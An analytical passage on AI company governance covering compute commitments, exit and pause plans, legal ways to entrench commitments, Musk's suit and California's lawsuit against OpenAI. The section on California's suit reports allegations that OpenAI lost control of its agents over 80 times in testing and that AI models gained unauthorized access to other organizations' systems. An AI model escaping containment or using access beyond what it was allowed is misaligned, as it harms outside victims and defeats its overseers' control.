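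By 10 November, Anthropic's compute commitments had reached $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The amount due that year is slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that about half of the total is due by the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045. Kahn reports that Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

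Anthropic could cancel some of these commitments. Reuters reported that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the computers, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). If the same proportion applied to the $900.9 billion, which is only a guess, Anthropic would still owe about $720 billion after it stopped work. Its existing cash and the money it raised at the listing, about $239 billion together, would cover about a third of that. Anthropic would probably go bankrupt, and its creditors would press for the sale of its models.

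Suppliers would lose less if they rented the computers to someone else, and a court would usually reduce what Anthropic owed by the amount they recovered. Anthropic could avoid bankruptcy if its suppliers recovered about two-thirds of the $720 billion, or somewhat less because many of the payments are years away. But the most likely customers for so many AI computers are Anthropic's rivals, so the less Anthropic has to pay to stop, the more computing power its rivals are likely to gain.

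Some of the equipment may be hard to rent out again. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) cites an analyst who considers Google's specialized chips a greater risk here than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them. In one $63 billion deal, Broadcom, which makes those chips, has promised to cover up to about $43 billion of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. This protects the lenders, but Broadcom would presumably try to recover the money from Anthropic.

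Another deal with Broadcom could make even a slowdown expensive. Anthropic may pay some of its lease bills by issuing up to $42 billion in notes at 9% interest. If it misses agreed revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, which would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. The notes could then convert into shares at a 15% discount to the market price. A long safety pause that cut revenue might trigger these terms.

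Anthropic can leave at least one of its large commitments cheaply. It agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Giving notice at the end of 2026 would cost about $3.75 billion, compared with $36 billion if Anthropic had to pay for the remaining 29 months. However, SpaceX can also cancel when Anthropic needs the capacity. A developer with an exit plan could instead ask for the right to cancel for an agreed fee only if the plan's trigger is met. Suppliers would charge more for this, but the company would know in advance how much stopping would cost.

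### Where the staff and customers would go

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, Kahn reports. If Claude disappeared, they would buy a similar model from OpenAI or Google, and many of Anthropic's researchers would probably find jobs at those two companies.

Closing a company that spends more on safety than its competitors could leave the world with about as much AI development and less work on safety. For example, if one of three equal-sized developers spends 20% of its research budget on safety and the other two spend 5%, the three together spend 10%. If the first company closes and all its resources move to the other two, total research stays the same, but the share spent on safety falls to 5%. If only half of its resources move and the rest leave the industry,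 total research falls by a sixth and safety research by 58%.

Closing could still do some good by persuading a government to act, or by removing a competitor that the others felt they had to beat. The plan in OpenAI's Charter has an advantage over a plain shutdown, because the company would help a project chosen for its caution, whereas after a shutdown the staff and computers would go to whoever pays most.

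### What companies stopped voluntarily in 2026

Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident of its additional safeguards, according to AP. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

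So both companies were willing to delay some valuable work when they saw a specific danger. But they kept selling their existing products, and investors still valued each at more than $1 trillion in November. These pauses cost the companies so little that they are weak evidence that either would give up its business.

Anthropic has also become less willing to promise a pause in advance. In February 2026, it removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's worry about less careful rivals is reasonable, as the example of the three developers shows. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company won't slow the frontier of AI development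 on its own.

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop if someone else was ahead. Anthropic now says it will consider pausing only if it is well ahead. Neither company would have to stop in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

Even a long pause is not an exit, because the shareholders still own the whole company and its directors can decide to resume work at any time. If a developer worth $1.5 trillion delays all its profits by two years, and investors discount future profits at 10% a year, the company is still worth about $1.24 trillion.

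A plan could turn a long pause into an exit by setting a deadline. For example, if the company hadn't met agreed safety conditions after three years, it would have to hand its model weights to a custodian and begin to dissolve. The deadline would give the owners a strong reason to declare the conditions met just before it passed, so an outside panel should decide whether the company may resume work.

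## Making the plan hold when it becomes costly

If a company's owners can abolish an outside panel, the panel can't control when the company resumes work. Return caps, windfall clauses and trusts have the same weakness.

### Five ways to entrench a commitment

A company can write the commitment into its charter, attach it to a special share, promise it in a contract, place it under charity law or rely on a statute. The table gives the usual American rules.

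| Method | Who can change it | Who can sue | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter provision that needs a supermajority | The board and the required share of the stockholders | Stockholders | Block or cancel an act that breaks the charter |
| Special share held by an outsider | The board and stockholders, with the holder's consent | The holder | The same, plus a quick ruling on who the rightful directors are |
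| Contract | The parties | The parties, and anyone else the contract names | Damages, or sometimes performance |
| Charity law | The nonprofit's board for future work, but usually not for assets it already holds | The attorney general and the nonprofit's directors | Remove directors, recover assets or redirect them |
| Statute | The legislature | Usually a regulator or the attorney general | Penalties, and an order to comply |

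In a Delaware corporation, the board has to propose a charter amendment before the stockholders can vote on it. The amendment then needs a majority of all the votes, unless the charter requires more. If the charter requires 80% to remove a profit-sharing commitment, the company also needs 80% to lower that requirement, so anyone with just over 20% of the votes can block either change. This protects the commitment only if someone with that many votes wants to keep it. If breaking the commitment would make every stockholder richer, the company may get 80% almost as easily as 51%.

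A company could also use a merger to get out of its plan. Delaware courts have held that a clause protecting a class of stock against charter amendments doesn't necessarily protect it when the company merges into another company with a different charter. The clause should therefore cover changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

A special share gives the veto to someone who doesn't profit from the breach, and a court can act without first putting a price on the harm. But the company can still persuade the holder to consent. At OpenAI that might not be difficult, since most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. At Anthropic, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

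A contract can constrain a company only if the other party refuses to change it, and Microsoft agreed with OpenAI to rewrite their AGI clause. Requiring the consent of more parties would make a promise harder to escape. If a company has a 50% chance of persuading one organization to release it from a promise, it has only a 3% chance of persuading all of five organizations that decide independently. But requiring all five to consent would also make it very hard to correct a mistake in the contract. The drafter might instead require the consent of four, which raises the chance of release to 19%, or three, which raises it back to 50%.

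Charity law offers the strongest remedies, but very few people can use them. California's attorney general can authorize a private party to sue in the state's name, so a well-funded watchdog group could bring a case that the attorney general's office has no time for.

A statute binds a company whether or not its owners still support the plan, but some statutes only enforce what the company has chosen to promise. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new "Frontier Governance Framework" to comply with this law and with European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework is weaker than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework and omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches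 a critical level of capability. A legislature can prevent companies from weakening their promises in this way by writing the minimum content into the law.

### Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against public interests. The law doesn't fix how much weight each gets. A decision stands if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a result that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve.

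Stockholders can sue over the balance if together they own at least 2% of the shares, but people the company harms can't. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 2% came to roughly $19 billion. After the listing, about 24,100 shares at $83 each would meet the $2 million threshold.

This makes it much easier to sue, but the plaintiff could just as well be a stockholder who thinks the directors care too little about profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* found very little public litigation against directors over a company's purpose. Weiss adds that Silicon Valley's culture discourages investors from suing, and that startups can have them promise in advance not to sue.

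The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years. Delaware law doesn't require the company to publish the report or hire anyone to check it, but the charter can require both.

Until 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation needed the votes of two-thirds of its stock to give up that status. Delaware then removed the rule, so an ordinary majority is now enough unless the charter requires more. Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the general votes through their special share alone. Under the default rule, they could end the company's status once the board had proposed it, so the directors elected by the trust would be the main obstacle. OpenAI Group can't change its mission without the OpenAI Foundation's consent.

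### How xAI dropped the status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of the company's effect on society and a published report, according to The Decoder. xAI gave up the status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

Hardly anyone noticed that xAI had stopped being a public benefit corporation. Fortune (2025) still listed it as one in May 2025. Musk's own lawyer did the same that month in court papers against OpenAI, according to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's reporting. According to the same summary, xAI never published the expected impact reports, and an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, discovered the change in the company's filings. The group accused xAI of using the status for publicity.

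xAI may have thought it was giving up very little. Directors of an ordinary corporation can already consider the public, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites scholars who regard the benefit corporation as nearly redundant for that reason. But a status that makes so little difference to its directors also gives the public little protection. A vote is no safeguard either in a company whose founder controls most of the votes, as Musk presumably did. A charter could at least require 90 days' public notice before the vote, and an outsider's consent.

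### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case, and sued again in federal court in August. He accused OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust by using a charity to build a business, and of enriching themselves unjustly, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. He testified, "I gave them free funding to create a startup" (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

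Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, reverse the 2025 recapitalization and make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* puts the sum at $150 billion. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused in 2025 to block the restructuring before a trial, and had dismissed some of his other claims, including false advertising.

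The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came with no binding promise that OpenAI would remain purely a nonprofit. They also said Musk had pushed for a for-profit company, had tried to control it, and had sued only after founding a competitor. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm. CBS News quotes testimony that the arm had created about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit.

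On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the case. She said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" because so much evidence supported the finding.

The law gave Musk three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He sued in August 2024, so he was too late for any harm before August 2021 on the first claim and August 2022 on the second. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives a cutoff of November 2021 for a third claim, presumably because Musk added Microsoft to the case in November 2024. Musk said he hadn't understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023, but the jury thought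 he knew, or should have known, much earlier.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. That summer, International Business Times still reported only that he had promised to appeal. The appeal that made headlines in July was in a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets (Blumberg, *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*).

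The verdict left open whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust and whether OpenAI broke one. But it shows a serious problem for anyone who hopes to enforce an exit plan, which is that the deadline to sue can pass before harm is easy to show. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019. A three-year claim over that announcement would have expired in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. A donor who sued in 2020 would have met the deadline but struggled to show harm, because the nonprofit still controlled the company and owned everything above the caps.

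A contract can reduce this problem. Delaware lets the parties to a written contract worth at least $100,000 set a deadline of up to 20 years for suing over it. The contract can also require the company to certify each year that it has kept its promise, so that a false certificate gives the other side a new claim. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, which is longer than a donor has.

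### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, declined to join Musk's case in 2025, but on 16 November 2026 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper containment even though it knew they were dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

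The suit claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people. Bonta wants the court to order safer practices and take away any profits from the misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

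If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000 in penalties, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled, and a million misled customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The order to change its testing could cost OpenAI more than either sum.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Models from Anthropic and Meta did also gain unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, as Not For Private Gain notes, though it considers OpenAI's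 incident arguably the most serious. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

Neither claim depends on a nonprofit's control of OpenAI. Bonta could have brought the same suit against a developer that had never promised to serve anyone but its shareholders. He has not asked the court to decide whether OpenAI's directors put the mission first in safety decisions, as the 2025 conditions require. The suit also names the Foundation as a defendant, so the state holds OpenAI's overseer responsible along with the company.

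The claim about deception could still be useful for exit plans. If a company tells the public that it will share its profits or submit to an outside panel, and secretly does neither, a state may be able to sue without being a party to any contract. But a company can avoid such a suit by withdrawing the promise openly.

Bonta also sued even though California had a strong financial reason to leave the industry alone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and this helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. The lawsuit is encouraging for people who want states to enforce these commitments, but a cyberattack with outside victims is much easier to explain to voters than a nonprofit board that deferred too readily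 to managers.

### The cost of acting alone

Even if the plan is legally enforceable, a company may want to abandon it because its competitors have no such plan. Weiss argues that founders, investors and employees traditionally expect a chance of very high profits, and that a startup that can't offer this can't compete with large technology companies for money and staff. He thinks the disadvantages of these structures are too great for most AI startups.

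The size of the disadvantage depends on the promise. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion, including the new money, raises $50 billion by selling 5% of its shares. The windfall clause in the earlier example, which took about 7% off a leading developer's value, would force the company to sell 5.4% to raise the same sum. A cap that removed three-quarters of investors' average return would force it to sell 20%. A company can accept selling 5.4% instead of 5% for years, but one that must raise money every few months can't keep selling a fifth of its shares each time.

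The record mostly fits this arithmetic. Anthropic and OpenAI have very unusual boards, but about $183 billion of venture capital was linked to them in 2026, so limits on control haven't frightened investors away. However, both were already leaders that investors were eager to fund, and neither capped returns. When OpenAI did have caps, investors made their money conditional on removing them. Altman had good reason to make a strong case for a conventional structure, but in 2025 he said only that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company", according to Fortune. We can't tell from this evidence how a young startup with an unusual structure would do.

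There is less evidence about staff. Some researchers want to work for a company that limits itself, and others want the most valuable stock. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers with large stakes in a startup's future profits, and argues that plans have to restrain them as well as ordinary shareholders. OpenAI had told its employees in their contracts that the nonprofit mission came first, but most of them still threatened to leave in 2023. So a warning in the employment contract isn't enough. A company could also pay staff partly in cash, or in something else that doesn't lose value when a release is late.

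A joint commitment would remove much of the disadvantage, because investors and researchers couldn't escape the limit by moving to another signatory. A company could sign first without risk if its promise took effect only when developers responsible for three-quarters of the industry's computing had signed too. But any developer with more than a quarter could then block the arrangement by staying out. Investors could still move their money to chipmakers or to a new developer that hadn't signed.

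Antitrust law is another obstacle. If rivals agreed to cap what employees could earn from their stock, American prosecutors might treat it as a conspiracy to hold down pay. An agreement to give away a share of extreme profits would be easier to defend, since it wouldn't raise prices or restrict what anyone sells. A joint slowdown would be riskier because it would limit output.

A joint commitment also helps mostly before the trigger is reached. If one signatory pulls far ahead, the others can no longer punish it for leaving, just when it has the most to gain by doing so. A legal requirement is stronger because the government can still enforce it against the winner. It would also solve the antitrust problem and cover domestic companies that refuse to sign. Developers abroad would keep their advantage unless their own governments passed similar laws.

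Weiss's other objection would still apply under such a law. He argues that a structure is worth requiring only if it changes what companies do, and he doubts that most structures would. This is a good reason not to require every startup to copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's board, but a weaker argument against a law that requires a payment or an outside safety test, because an official can check whether the company complied.

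### What a stock listing changes

A listed company has to publish audited accounts, large contracts and dealings with its own directors. An American one must also report a charter amendment, generally within four business days, so it couldn't drop its public benefit status as quietly as xAI did. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. If the prospectus describes the exit plan and its likely cost, shareholders will find it hard to claim later that they bought without knowing about it.

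Dispersed ownership can make a supermajority rule much stronger, because many small shareholders never vote. If the holders of only 70% of the shares take part, an amendment that needs 80% of all shares fails even when everyone who votes supports it. The rule then protects a good commitment but also stops the company from strengthening a weak one, so a drafter should get the terms right before the company goes public.

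The pressure toward profit also increases, as Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift predicts. Employees can sell their stock and see every day what a delay has cost them. At Anthropic's first closing price, a 1% fall in the shares would reduce the company's market value by $17.5 billion. Votes held by founders, a trust or a nonprofit stop disappointed shareholders from acting directly, but the company may still need their money.

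OpenAI is reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm before listing that the Foundation will keep its Class N powers and that the safety committee will keep its contractual rights. Underwriters and new investors will have their own views on both, and OpenAI will be negotiating with them when it most wants the listing to succeed.

### Signs that a commitment is weakening

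A company rarely begins by announcing that it will break its promise. Some earlier signs are visible from outside:

- The company misses its own review dates. OpenAI undertook to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 it hadn't updated the document for 17 months.
- A firm duty becomes optional. The older framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations, while the newer one says that it "may solicit and obtain input".
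- The company sets the rules after the event. OpenAI had planned to update its framework before any model reached a critical level of capability, but it gave its Astra model that rating first.
- A promise disappears from new documents, though nobody withdraws it. OpenAI's 2026 principles leave out its promise to stop competing with a careful rival, even though the 2025 conditions require OpenAI Group to adopt the Charter that contains it.
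- The overseers have powers but no staff, and nobody outside knows what those powers cover.

Most of these have innocent explanations. Safety policies have to change as the technology does, and a company may miss a deadline because it is busy dealing with the problem the policy covers. One lapse is therefore weak evidence, but several that all favor the company are much stronger evidence, especially if it won't explain them.

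New investment that depends on changing the exit plan is a more urgent warning sign. OpenAI first publicly confirmed its plan to restructure about ten months before the deal closed, and critics and the two attorneys general used that time to keep the nonprofit in control.
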